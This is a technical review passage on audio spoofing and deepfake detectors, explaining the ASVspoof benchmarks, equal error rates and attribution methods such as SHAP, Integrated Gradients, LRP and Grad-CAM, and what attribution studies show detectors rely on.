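# Explainable AI and adversarial training for audio spoofing detectors

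## What a spoofing detector does and why two remedies were proposed

An audio spoofing detector estimates whether a speech recording is bona fide, meaning real human speech recorded directly, or spoofed, meaning speech replayed from a recording or produced by a machine. Researchers also call it a countermeasure, an anti-spoofing system or an audio deepfake detector. Current detectors are mostly neural networks, and most of them return a single number. Critics object that this number comes without reasons and that a small, deliberately computed change to the recording can reverse the verdict based on it.

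### Speaker verification and the ways of fooling it

Audio spoofing detection grew out of automatic speaker verification, which lets a telephone bank or a door lock check a person's identity by voice. *Spoofing-robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (Ge, 2024) describes how this works. A customer enrols by recording a voice sample. When a caller later claims to be that customer, a neural network converts the enrolment sample and the new recording into speaker embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a voice. Another component compares the two embeddings, and the system accepts the caller if they are similar enough. The training data usually contain only genuine speech, so the network is trained to tell people apart but not to tell a person from a machine.

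*ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) describes three main ways to attack a speaker verification system. The easiest is replay, in which the attacker secretly records the victim and plays the recording back with ordinary consumer equipment. Speech synthesis turns typed text into speech in the victim's voice, and voice conversion makes another person's natural speech sound like the victim. Human mimicry is a fourth possibility, but how much it threatens verification systems remains unclear. The paper also distinguishes two settings. In logical access, the attacker feeds synthetic or converted speech directly into the system, as over a telephone line. In physical access, the threat is replay, and the sound travels through a room to a fixed microphone, as at a warehouse door.

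*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) reports a verification system with an error rate of 5% against ordinary impostors but much higher rates against spoofed speech. The usual protection against spoofing is to run a detector alongside the verifier. A caller is accepted only if the detector classifies the speech as genuine and the verifier matches the voice to the claimed speaker.

Speech deepfake detection also involves deciding whether speech is real or fake, but without a claimed identity, an enrolment sample or an access decision. The detector has only a recording, such as one sent to a newsroom or posted online. In the review *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2025, last revised November 2026), King notes that "countermeasure" implies an attack on an automated system, while "deepfake detector" implies an attack on a human listener. The underlying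 classifiers are essentially the same.

### From a recording to a verdict

Suppose a newspaper receives a ten-second voice message in which a politician appears to admit taking a bribe. At 16,000 samples a second, the usual rate in this field, the file holds 160,000 numbers. Many detectors use only some of them. For example, the two baseline systems in the ASVspoof 5 challenge take four seconds, or 64,000 samples.

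The front end of the detector turns these samples into features. Older front ends compute features that an engineer specified in advance, such as a spectrogram, which gives the energy in each frequency band at each moment, or linear frequency cepstral coefficients, which summarize the spectrum compactly and keep more high-frequency detail than the features common in speech recognition. Newer front ends are neural networks. The back end, a classifier, condenses the features into one score. Ge gives the usual convention, in which a higher score means stronger support for bona fide speech, but some systems reverse it. *VeriSpoof* (Xiao and Dang, 2026) describes a detector built on an audio language model, in which a score above zero means "spoofed".

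Somebody still has to choose a threshold, and the right choice depends on how common fakes are and how serious each kind of mistake is, neither of which can be learned from the recording. The ASVspoof 5 organisers assumed that 5% of recordings are spoofed and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine clip. Under those assumptions, a detector whose scores are calibrated, meaning that a given score stands for a given strength of evidence, has one correct threshold, which anyone can calculate beforehand. Several of the best entries ranked clips very well but failed badly at that threshold. Their developers had scaled the scores to between 0 and 1, and the threshold was below 0, so these systems accepted every fake.

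### The equal error rate

The field's standard measure, the equal error rate (EER), captures how well a detector ranks clips. It is the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts the same share of spoofed clips as it rejects of bona fide ones. For example, if a detector tested on 1,000 spoofed and 1,000 bona fide clips accepts 20 of the spoofed clips and rejects 20 of the bona fide ones at that threshold, the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate are both 20/1,000, and the EER is 2%. A lower EER is better. The evaluator uses the correct labels to find this threshold, so the EER shows how well a detector could separate the two classes, but not whether its operator would have picked a good threshold.

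Random scores give an EER of about 50%. An EER above that means that spoofed clips as a group score higher than genuine ones. At an EER of 60%, for example, the detector accepts 600 of the 1,000 spoofed clips and rejects 600 of the 1,000 bona fide ones, and swapping the two labels would lower the EER to 40%. Khan, Malik and colleagues (2022) tested detectors developed for synthetic and converted speech on a corpus of replayed speech in their survey *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures*, and several had EERs above 50%. An attacker can also push the EER above 50% by altering the spoofed clips to raise their scores. Studies of such attacks therefore report both a clean EER, measured on unaltered clips, and an adversarial EER, measured on a test where the spoofed clips carry the attacker's changes.

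Some leaderboards use a pooled EER, which *Speech DF Arena* (2025) computes by combining the scores from all its data sets and finding the single threshold at which the two error rates are equal. This is a harder test than using a separate threshold for each set, because it penalizes a detector whose scores drift from one set to the next. Plain accuracy can make a useless system look good. The evaluation part of ASVspoof 2019's logical access data has 63,882 spoofed clips and 7,355 bona fide ones, so a program that called everything spoofed would be right about 90% of the time.

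### The data sets and the detectors

Research on explanations and on attacks repeatedly uses two data sets from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges whose organisers release labelled speech and compare the detectors that other groups build. ASVspoof 2019 LA is the logical access part of the 2019 edition. The figures below for ASVspoof 5 are for its stand-alone detection track.

| | ASVspoof 2019 LA | ASVspoof 5 |
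|---|---|---|
| Genuine speech | recorded in a hemi-anechoic chamber | crowdsourced, on many devices |
| Speakers, training / evaluation | 20 / 67 | 400 / 737 |
| Training clips, bona fide / spoofed | 2,580 / 22,800 | 18,797 / 163,560 |
| Evaluation clips, bona fide / spoofed | 7,355 / 63,882 | 138,688 / 542,086 |
| Attacks in the evaluation part | 13, of which 11 are absent from training | 16, all absent from training |
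| Attacks with adversarial filters | none | 7 of the 16 |

The newer set is also harder because its contributors could query stand-in detectors while tuning their synthesis and conversion systems. Even the attacks without adversarial filters therefore come from people who had some practice at getting past a detector.

The detectors fall into a few families. LCNN, the light convolutional neural network, is fairly small and usually takes hand-designed features such as the cepstral coefficients described above. The RawNet models take the raw waveform instead. RawNet2 passes it through 20 band-pass filters, a stack of convolutional blocks and a recurrent layer that summarizes the frames of the whole clip. RawNet3 is a later model in the same line. AASIST keeps a RawNet2-type encoder and adds graph attention, which weighs the relations between different moments and frequency regions before the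 model produces the score.

The dominant family of detectors now builds on pretrained speech encoders such as wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, which are large networks that learn general patterns of speech from many unlabelled recordings. A developer then adds a small classifier and, in many cases, continues training on labelled bona fide and spoofed clips. The ASVspoof 5 results show how much this helped. RawNet2 and AASIST, both strong on earlier editions, had EERs of 36.04% and 29.12%. The best system limited to the challenge's own training data reached 8.61%, and the best system allowed to use outside data and pretrained models reached 2.59%. In July 2026 *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reported a pooled EER of 1.454% over the Speech DF Arena test sets, lower than any public system on the leaderboard at that time. Xiao and Dang's model, in the version trained on more data, reached 2.14%, the best among systems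 with downloadable weights.

A detector's low error rate on familiar data does not always carry over to new data. Khan and colleagues found that AASIST's EER rose from 0.83% on the 2019 data to 15.84% on the 2021 edition. King describes work by Ge and others in which the experimenters retrained a speech generator with trivial differences, or only changed its random seed, without trying to fool the detectors. The detectors still failed on attacks from their own training data.

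### Two complaints and two remedies

The newspaper can do little with the score it now has for the voice message. In a 2022 survey, Khan and colleagues argued that developers design detectors for batch analysis of large collections, whereas a journalist or police officer may have only a few recordings. The probability that a recording is fake is of little value to these users if they can't confirm it, and they commonly need an explanation before anyone will believe the analysis in print or in court. Khan and colleagues concluded that explanation methods should be introduced early in the work.

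Simple arithmetic supports them. If 50 of 1,000 recordings are spoofed, the share that the ASVspoof 5 organisers assumed, a detector that misclassifies 2% of each class flags 49 of the 50 fakes and also 19 of the 950 genuine recordings, so more than a quarter of its alarms are false. The politician's message could be a fake or a false alarm. Better calibration would help an editor judge how much weight to give the detector's score, but it would not identify anything in the recording that another expert could examine.

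Several generations of detectors have drawn the same complaint, that they do not explain their decisions. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) argues that modern systems reduce an entire utterance to one scalar without indicating which stretch of speech contains the traces of spoofing or which acoustic features triggered the prediction. Xiao and Dang start from a voice message submitted as evidence, where the legal difficulty is that "a conclusion that cannot be explained cannot be contested."

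Deliberate tampering is the other problem. An attacker can compute an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the spoofed recording that moves its score across the threshold. Malafide, one of the filters in ASVspoof 5, works in a related way, with the attacker optimising it to remove the traces that a detector relies on. According to King's review, attackers are likely to take this route because the best detectors essentially pick up low-level artefacts in the waveform, and misleading such a detector is easier than generating speech so natural that it leaves no artefacts.

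Each complaint has its own proposed remedy. Attribution methods explain a verdict by scoring how much each part of the recording, whether a moment, a frequency band or a speech sound, counted for or against it. Adversarial training makes the detector more robust by generating clips perturbed to mislead it during training and teaching it to label them correctly.

Making a detector transparent does not make it robust, or vice versa. A detector is transparent if a person can see what its verdict rests on, and robust if the verdict survives an attacker's changes. King describes a rule-based method that searches the spectrogram for defects, including stretches with no energy at all. Such digital silence is suspicious because a real microphone always picks up some background noise. The verdict is fully transparent, since an analyst can point to the gap and anyone can check it. It is also easy to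 defeat, because an attacker can also see what to change. Researchers got past a detector that depended on digital silence by adding noise to the whole signal, or by replacing the empty stretches with a recording of a quiet room.

Khan and colleagues discuss a defence that combined smoothing filters with adversarial training. It made a detector harder to fool with one standard attack, though they expected it to be less effective against unfamiliar attacks. The detector still returned only a score, so a journalist would have been no better able to defend its verdict.

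King distinguishes two kinds of transparency. Explainability means that someone can understand the reasons for a decision without having to look inside the system, and it matters most to users. Interpretability means looking inside to see which processes led to the decision, and it is more useful to developers who want to know their model's strengths and weaknesses. Other writers use the words more loosely. Ge, for example, classes heat maps of a detector's input as explainability but names an interpretable system as the goal. King's distinction is still useful because a detector can satisfy users without showing developers how it works. It might label a clip fake and give as its reason that a particular voice conversion program produced it from a particular person's speech. A user can understand that reason and look for evidence against it, even if the networks that identified the program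 and the speaker are themselves opaque.

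## How attribution methods assign credit for a verdict

An attribution method gives each part of a recording a number, called its credit, which is usually positive if the part raised the detector's score and negative if it lowered it. Plotted over the recording, the credits form an attribution map. The common methods are post-hoc, meaning that they work on detectors that weren't designed to be interpretable. Researchers developed most of them for image classifiers between 2013 and 2017 and later applied them to audio.

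The methods divide credit by different rules, and a toy detector with two inputs shows the differences in numbers small enough to check by hand. Its score is

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + x₁

At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the score is 6 + 2 = 8. The 2 belongs to x₁. The 6 comes from a product that vanishes if either input is zero, so either input could be credited with all of it. The methods differ mostly in how they assign this 6. Such products are common in real detectors because attention layers multiply one quantity computed from the recording by another.

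### Gradients

The gradient of the score with respect to an input is how fast the score changes when that input changes slightly. In the toy detector, the gradient is x₂ + 1 = 4 with respect to x₁ and x₁ = 2 with respect to x₂. A gradient saliency map shows this rate for every part of the input, as *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) did for image classifiers. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network and works for any detector made of differentiable operations, from LCNN to the large pretrained encoders.

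A saliency map shows where a slight change to the input would move the score fastest. An attacker needs the same information to compute an adversarial perturbation. The map does not show what produced the current score. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit even though it is the only input. Saliency maps also usually show the absolute value of the gradient, which hides whether a part of the input counted for or against the verdict, as Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

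Multiplying each gradient by its input restores the sign and the scale. The toy detector's credits are then 4 × 2 = 8 and 2 × 3 = 6. They add up to 14, although the score is only 8, because the rule credits the full product of the two inputs to each of them.

### Occlusion

Occlusion credits part i of the input with the drop in score when that part is replaced by something neutral. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied it to images by covering one portion at a time. With zero as the replacement, x₁ gets 8 − f(0, 3) = 8 and x₂ gets 8 − f(2, 0) = 6. These match gradient times input only because the toy score is linear in each input when the other is held fixed.

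Occlusion needs no access to the detector's internals, so it works even on a commercial service that returns only a score. It is slow, since every part needs its own run, and the result depends on the size of the part. Removing x₁ and x₂ together lowers the score by 8, not 14. Speech can produce the opposite error. If a synthesiser leaves the same trace in every vowel, silencing one vowel barely changes the score, so each vowel gets little credit even though the verdict depends on all of them together. The edited clip may also be unlike anything in the training data, for example when a word is suddenly cut to silence in the middle. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that this alone can lower the score.

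### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The players join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which the winnings rise on arrival. That amount depends on who has already joined, so the rule averages it over every possible order. For a detector, the players are the parts of the recording, and v(S) is the score when only the parts in the set S are present. With n parts, the credit of part i is

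φᵢ = Σ (s! (n − s − 1)! / n!) × (v(S with i) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and s is the number of parts in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the parts in which exactly those in S come before i.

In the toy detector, let an absent input be zero. If x₁ joins first, it raises the score from 0 to f(2, 0) = 2, and x₂ then adds 6. If x₂ joins first, it adds nothing, because f(0, 3) = 0, and x₁ then adds 8. Averaging over the two orders gives (2 + 8)/2 = 5 for x₁ and (6 + 0)/2 = 3 for x₂. These credits add up to the full score of 8, and each input gets half of the product term.

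Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that among explanations that assign each part of the input a credit and add up the credits, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The credits must sum to the difference between the detector's score and a base value. An absent part must get zero credit. If the detector changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, that part's credit must not fall. The proof does not define what "absent" means for a stretch of sound.

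Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for a recording, since even 30 parts have more than a billion subsets. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed approximations under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), in which v(S) is the detector's expected score given only the parts in S. Kernel SHAP scores the clip with various subsets of its parts present and fits a linear formula with one coefficient per part. If the fit gives the subsets the right weights, the coefficients are the Shapley values. LIME, an older method, fits the same kind of formula but chooses the weights by rule of thumb, so its coefficients are not in general the Shapley values. Both methods use only the detector's inputs and outputs, not its internal workings.

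Deep SHAP is faster but needs access to the network. It compares the clip with a reference and passes the difference in score back through the layers. It assumes that the parts of the input vary independently, but the harmonics of a voice rise and fall together. It also assumes that the network is linear, which no neural detector is.

Ge, Patino and colleagues (2021) introduced Deep SHAP to spoofing detection in *Explaining Deep Learning Models for Spoofing and Deepfake Detection*. They treated every cell of a spectrogram as a player, about a quarter of a million for a four-second clip, and computed the reference from 20 utterances. GradientSHAP, another variant used on spoofing detectors, averages gradients at random points between a reference and the clip.

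### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the flat-gradient problem by starting from a baseline x′, moving to the actual input x in a straight line, and averaging the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The point a fraction α of the way from the baseline (0, 0) to the toy input is (2α, 3α). The gradient for x₁ there is 3α + 1, which averages 2.5 along the path, so x₁ gets a credit of 2 × 2.5 = 5. The gradient for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so x₂ gets 3 × 1 = 3. In the flat example above, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the input gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full rise in the score.

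The credits always add up to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over small steps, and completeness provides a check on the approximation. Twenty steps on the toy detector give 5.15 and 3.15, a total of 8.3 instead of 8. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5%, and they advise adding steps if it does not. The method works on any differentiable detector and needs one gradient computation per step.

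Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the same attributions for the toy detector but not in general. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two inputs, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

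When the input is a waveform and the baseline is all zeros, every point on the straight line between them is the same recording at a lower volume. If a developer trained the detector only on clips scaled to the same peak level, most of those points are unlike any recording in the training data.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces the score back through the network to find which inputs supplied the activity that produced it. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total, which they call relevance, to stay the same from layer to layer. A neuron k passes its relevance Rₖ down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

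relevance passed from k to i = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the output of neuron i, wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron k, and the sum covers all neurons that feed k. Implementations add a small constant, ε, to avoid division by zero. Ancona and colleagues proved that in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, this rule produces the same map as gradient times input.

Bach and colleagues present LRP as a set of constraints that many different rules can satisfy. The choice of rule matters most where a network multiplies two signals, as attention does. In the toy detector, the final addition passes 6 to the product and 2 to x₁, but the proportional rule does not cover how to split the 6 between x₁ and x₂. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) treats attention weights as constants, so the other factor receives all 6. The credits for x₁ and x₂ would then be 2 and 6 if x₁ were the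 attention weight, or 8 and 0 if x₂ were. AttnLRP, a later variant that *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes, gives each factor half, so the credits are 5 and 3. Relevance can then continue into the computation that set the attention weights, whereas none reaches it if the weights are treated as constants, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains.

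Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different credits to two networks that compute the same function. In the toy detector, rewriting the formula as x₁(x₂ + 1) changes the credits but not the score. The detector now multiplies 2 by 4, and the equal split gives 4 to each factor. LRP then divides the second factor's 4 between x₂ and the constant, so x₁ gets 4, x₂ gets 3 and the constant gets 1.

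LRP therefore works with any architecture that has a known rule for every type of layer. These rules are simple for convolutional networks, but transformers need the special rules above. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski, 2026) studies LRP on spectrogram-based detectors, including the attention-based Audio Spectrogram Transformer.

### Grad-CAM

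Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) stops at a layer inside the network and shows which positions in that layer support a chosen class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, whose layers consist of feature maps, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Liu, in *Explainable AI (XAI) for Partially Spoofed Audio Detection with Grad-CAM*, writes the method out for a spoofing detector with a single time axis. With T time frames, feature maps Aₖ and a class score y:

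αₖ = (1/T) Σₜ ∂y/∂Aₖ(t)

L(t) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ(t))

The weight αₖ is the average gradient for feature map k, and the map L is the sum of the feature maps, weighted by αₖ. The ReLU discards evidence against the class. Most detectors have one output for bona fide and one for spoofed, so an analyst can draw a map for each. Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026) do this in *Why Do You Say It Like That?* and note that both maps can have non-zero values for the same clip. Showing only the spoofed map therefore leaves out any evidence that the clip is real.

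Averaging the gradient over time hides differences in how sensitive the score is to each moment. Suppose a feature map has values 2 and 3 at two moments, with gradients 4 and 2. The average gradient is 3, so the attribution map gives 3 × 2 = 6 and 3 × 3 = 9. The second moment ranks higher although the score is twice as sensitive to the first. The attribution map is also coarse, because it has only as many positions as the layer. Selvaraju and colleagues' image maps measured 14 by 14. But computing the map takes only one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

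Selvaraju and colleagues recommend applying Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layers, where features are already abstract but still tied to a position. That advice is ambiguous for detectors built on pretrained encoders. The wav2vec 2.0 encoder has convolutional layers followed by transformer layers. In *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?*, Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025) applied Grad-CAM to the encoder's last convolutional layer, before any attention. Taylor and colleagues applied it to the convolutional classifier that follows the encoder, and Liu applied it to the final pooling layer. Maps from either end of the encoder are called Grad-CAM maps, but they are based on quite different signals.

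### Attention-based relevancy

Gradient Average Transformer Relevancy (GATR), which Grinberg and colleagues proposed, follows how the attention layers of a transformer pass information between moments of the recording. In such a layer, the new representation of each frame is a weighted mixture of all the frames, and an attention map A holds the weights, with one row for each receiving frame. GATR multiplies each weight by the gradient of the score with respect to it, discards negative products and averages over the layer's parallel attention heads. The result is a matrix Ā for each layer. A relevancy matrix R starts as the identity matrix, in which each frame depends only on itself, and every layer updates it:

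R ← R + ĀR

After the last layer, row t of R shows how much every other frame contributed to frame t. Image transformers have a summary token whose row gives the attribution for the whole verdict. The usual spoofing detectors have no such token, so GATR averages all the rows, giving more weight to frames whose attention weights in the final layer have larger gradients. Before averaging, it subtracts the identity matrix, because the diagonal would otherwise dominate the result.

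Suppose there are two frames and one attention layer, where Ā has rows (0.1, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.3) with weights 1 and 3. The first frame's credit is (0.1 + 3 × 0.2)/4 = 0.175, and the second frame's is (0.4 + 3 × 0.3)/4 = 0.325.

GATR works only on detectors with a transformer, such as the combined wav2vec 2.0 and AASIST model that Grinberg and colleagues tested it on. Like Grad-CAM, it cannot show evidence against a class. Subtracting the identity matrix also removes credit for information that a frame carries through the layers without mixing with other frames.

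### The choice of baseline

Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all need a baseline to stand in for missing input, and zero is only one choice. In the toy example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) reverses the ranking of the two inputs.

| Method | What the detector must provide | Credits for x₁ and x₂, baseline (0, 0) | Credits, baseline (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | gradients | 8 and 6 | none to choose |
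| Occlusion | scores only | 8 and 6 | 4 and 6 |
| Shapley values | scores only | 5 and 3 | 2.5 and 4.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | gradients | 5 and 3 | 2.5 and 4.5 |
| LRP, equal split of products | a rule for every layer | 5 and 3 | none to choose |
| Grad-CAM, inputs as two moments | feature maps and gradients | 6 and 9 | none to choose |

With the baseline moved to (1, 0), Integrated Gradients follows the path (1 + α, 3α). The average gradients are 2.5 and 1.5, and the distances travelled are 1 and 3, so the credits are 2.5 and 4.5. They add up to 7, because the score rises from 1 at the new baseline to 8 at the input. The earlier credits are also correct, but they explain the difference between 8 and 0 rather than between 8 and 1.

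For a waveform, a baseline of zeros is digital silence, one of the defects that the rule-based method in King's review searches for. Suppose a detector's spoof score is 1 − x, where x is the noise level in a pause between words, with x = 1 for an ordinary quiet room. A synthetic clip with a perfectly empty pause has x = 0 and gets the top score of 1, entirely because of the pause. With silence as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the pause (0 − 0) × (−1) = 0. With the quiet room as the baseline, it gives the pause (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1, the full credit. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) states that with a zero baseline, inputs at or near zero never appear on the map. A newspaper that relied on such a map would see the words of the politician's message highlighted, but not the suspicious pause.

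This matters in practice because some detectors do use pauses. Ge and colleagues, who drew their reference from real utterances rather than silence, found one that relied mostly on non-speech intervals. Grinberg and colleagues ran two SHAP variants on the same detector and the same genuine clip. GradientSHAP, with zeros as its baseline, highlighted the speech, while Deep SHAP, with 20 bona fide utterances as its reference, highlighted mainly the non-speech. The baseline is a likely but unproven cause of the difference, because the variants also differ in other ways.

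Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal. A black image meets both conditions for an object classifier, but an empty recording may get a strong spoof score from a spoofing detector. Setting every input value to zero also doesn't always represent silence. In a logarithmic spectrogram, zero stands for a power of one, and in the internal representation of a pretrained encoder, a vector of zeros may not correspond to any sound. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by converting a silent waveform into the spectrogram or representation they were studying.

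Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, use the average of all bona fide training frames as their baseline. They rejected zeros because the encoder had never processed anything like them, noise because it is not a meaningful reference for speech, and an average over all the data because it would contain traces of the spoofing attacks. Their claim that the resulting credits "strictly isolate" what spoofing did to the signal is too strong, because an average frame has no particular speaker, vowel or microphone. A genuine clip in an unusual voice also deviates from it, and the detector may react to that as well.

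*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored Integrated Gradients maps on how well they picked out the pixels that mattered to an image classifier. Changing only the baseline nearly doubled the score, from 0.156 with a zero baseline to 0.272 with an average image and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input. For a disputed recording, genuine speech over a similar channel seems a more useful baseline than silence, and a map is hard to interpret unless its maker reports the baseline.

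### What a map can be drawn over

Four seconds of speech can be divided into 64,000 waveform samples, about 200 frames of a pretrained encoder or perhaps 50 speech sounds. The analyst's choice of unit determines what an attribution map can show, and each choice leaves out some information.

Assigning credit to spectrogram cells locates evidence in both time and frequency, which suits detectors that take a spectrogram as input. Ge and colleagues' maps over single cells were so sparse that they could not display them clearly without smoothing, which distorts the values, so they averaged over time or over frequency instead. Averaging over frequency would hide a pattern they found in one spoofed clip, where the evidence at 0.5 kHz pointed to bona fide speech and the evidence at 0.6 kHz to spoofed speech. Each of their cells also covers a 64-millisecond window, so a one-millisecond click spreads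 over about eight columns. A magnitude spectrogram leaves out phase, the alignment of the waves at each frequency, so a map over it cannot show a phase error. For a detector that reads the waveform, Shen and colleagues put an inverse Fourier transform in front of the network, which lets them compute gradients for a spectrogram even though the detector receives only the waveform.

**Waveform samples** are the native input of RawNet2, AASIST and the pretrained encoders. A single sample means nothing to a listener. Speech also crosses zero hundreds of times a second, so a method that multiplies by the input gives no credit to some samples in the middle of a loud vowel. Shen and colleagues sum the credits over 20 milliseconds to make them readable. The resulting map shows which moments received credit but not which frequencies. GATR also gives a value for every sample, but it computes only one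 per encoder frame and interpolates between them, so its map is no more detailed than the frames.

Staněk and colleagues assigned credit to frames of a pretrained encoder, WavLM. They computed Integrated Gradients for every number in every layer, summed the results within each frame of about 20 milliseconds, and smoothed the sums over six frames. This gives one curve over time, in which positive values favour "spoofed" and negative values favour "bona fide". Summing removes frequency information and hides disagreement within a frame, because credits of +5 and −5 add up to zero. The timing is also inexact because attention has already mixed the frames, so the representation of a moment three seconds into the clip can contain information from the first second. A peak there shows where the detector used the evidence, which may not be where the evidence is in the sound.

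**Phonemes**, the speech sounds that a language distinguishes, are the easiest unit to discuss with an editor or a judge. Taylor and colleagues transcribe the clip with a speech recogniser, align the transcript with the sound and average the Grad-CAM values within each segment. A mistake in the transcript or the alignment therefore moves credit to the wrong sound. Averaging also dilutes a short glitch inside a long vowel and divides a glitch at the join between two sounds, which is a natural place for a synthesiser to fail. Taylor and colleagues keep pauses as separate segments. Shen and colleagues, who studied speaker and spoken command recognition, discarded everything between the words when they computed word-level credits. That was acceptable for their tasks, but with a spoofing detector it would hide whether the verdict depended on the pauses.

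## What attribution studies say detectors listen to

An attribution map shows which parts of a recording a method credits for a detector's score, but it does not establish that the score depends on them. Testing that requires changing those parts and running the detector again. The first studies of spoofing detectors relied mainly on maps. Later studies ran such tests more often, and the results did not always agree with the maps.

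### The SHAP studies of 2021 and 2022

Ge and colleagues brought SHAP to spoofing detection in 2021, comparing two convolutional detectors that take spectrograms as input. PC-DARTS has 0.1 million parameters and an architecture found by automatic search, while 2D-Res-TSSDNet has almost ten times as many parameters and a conventional design. For one clip from the ASVspoof 2019 LA evaluation data, SHAP attributed most of PC-DARTS's score to the intervals without speech. This surprised the researchers, who had assumed that a detector of fake speech would use the speech. They ran both detectors on another clip, and SHAP attributed 2D-Res-TSSDNet's score mainly to the speech.

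The paper shows maps for four clips picked as illustrations, so it is unclear how common either pattern is. The PC-DARTS maps were also noisier. Ge and colleagues suspected that the network's small size or its dilated convolutions, which skip some neighbouring inputs, caused this. Leaving dilated convolutions out of the architecture search gave steadier maps.

Ge, Todisco and Evans (2022), in *Explainable deepfake and spoofing detection*, studied the attacks rather than the detectors. For each of the six attacks in the ASVspoof 2019 training data (A01 to A06), they trained a detector on genuine speech and that attack alone, so that traces of other attacks would not show up in the SHAP maps. They computed SHAP values for 100 randomly chosen clips per attack, kept the highest 0.2% and looked and listened for regularities. They did this with 2D-Res-TSSDNet and a related model that takes the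 raw waveform.

| Attack | How the fake speech was made | Where the waveform detector's credit fell | Where the spectrogram detector's credit fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A01 | neural synthesis | vowels | low frequencies; in many clips, the first half second |
| A02 | neural synthesis | vowels, typically one dominant vowel | low frequencies and above 6 kHz; "s" sounds |
| A03 | neural synthesis | vowels, more thinly spread | low frequencies |
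| A04 | synthesis by joining recorded pieces | pauses, starts and ends of speech | whole spectrum; unvoiced sounds and clicks |
| A05 | neural voice conversion | vowels, starts of voicing | whole spectrum, strongest at low frequencies |
| A06 | voice conversion by filtering | audibly distorted sounds | below 3 kHz, in loud segments |

The two detectors often placed the evidence for the same attack in different parts of the clip. For A06, the spectrogram detector's attributions did not match the distortions that the waveform detector had picked out. The table therefore describes what each detector learned about an attack, which Ge and colleagues accept they could not separate from the attack itself. They say that pruning the input confirmed the influence of the top 0.2% of values, but they report no numbers for this, so the published findings rest on the attribution maps.

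The 2022 study's all-zero baseline may also partly explain the prominence of vowels, since it leaves little credit for quiet samples. An analyst examining a disputed recording also cannot train a matching detector, because nobody knows which attack produced the recording.

### Partially spoofed recordings

A forger could alter a message by replacing one word in a genuine recording, leaving almost all of the speech real. *How Do Neural Spoofing Countermeasures Detect Partially Spoofed Audio?* (2024) studies detectors on such clips, using Grad-CAM and a measure of how much each type of segment contributes to the verdict. For detectors trained on partially spoofed speech, the analysis attributed the verdict mainly to the transitions between real and synthetic audio. Detectors trained on wholly spoofed clips responded more to differences between the real and synthetic stretches themselves.

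*WeDefense* (2026), a software toolkit for detecting fake audio, includes a new implementation of the analysis. Across five types of segment in the PartialSpoof data set, the joined parts again contributed most. Both results are attribution maps, and if they are right, such a detector might also flag an honest interview that a producer had shortened.

Grinberg and colleagues applied the same measure to wholly spoofed speech with their GATR maps. They used ASVspoof 2019 and In-the-Wild, a collection of publicly available real and fake recordings of public figures. Non-speech regions mattered greatly for genuine clips. For fake clips, the importance of cues such as unstressed vowels and voice onsets varied considerably between the two data sets.

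### Speech sounds

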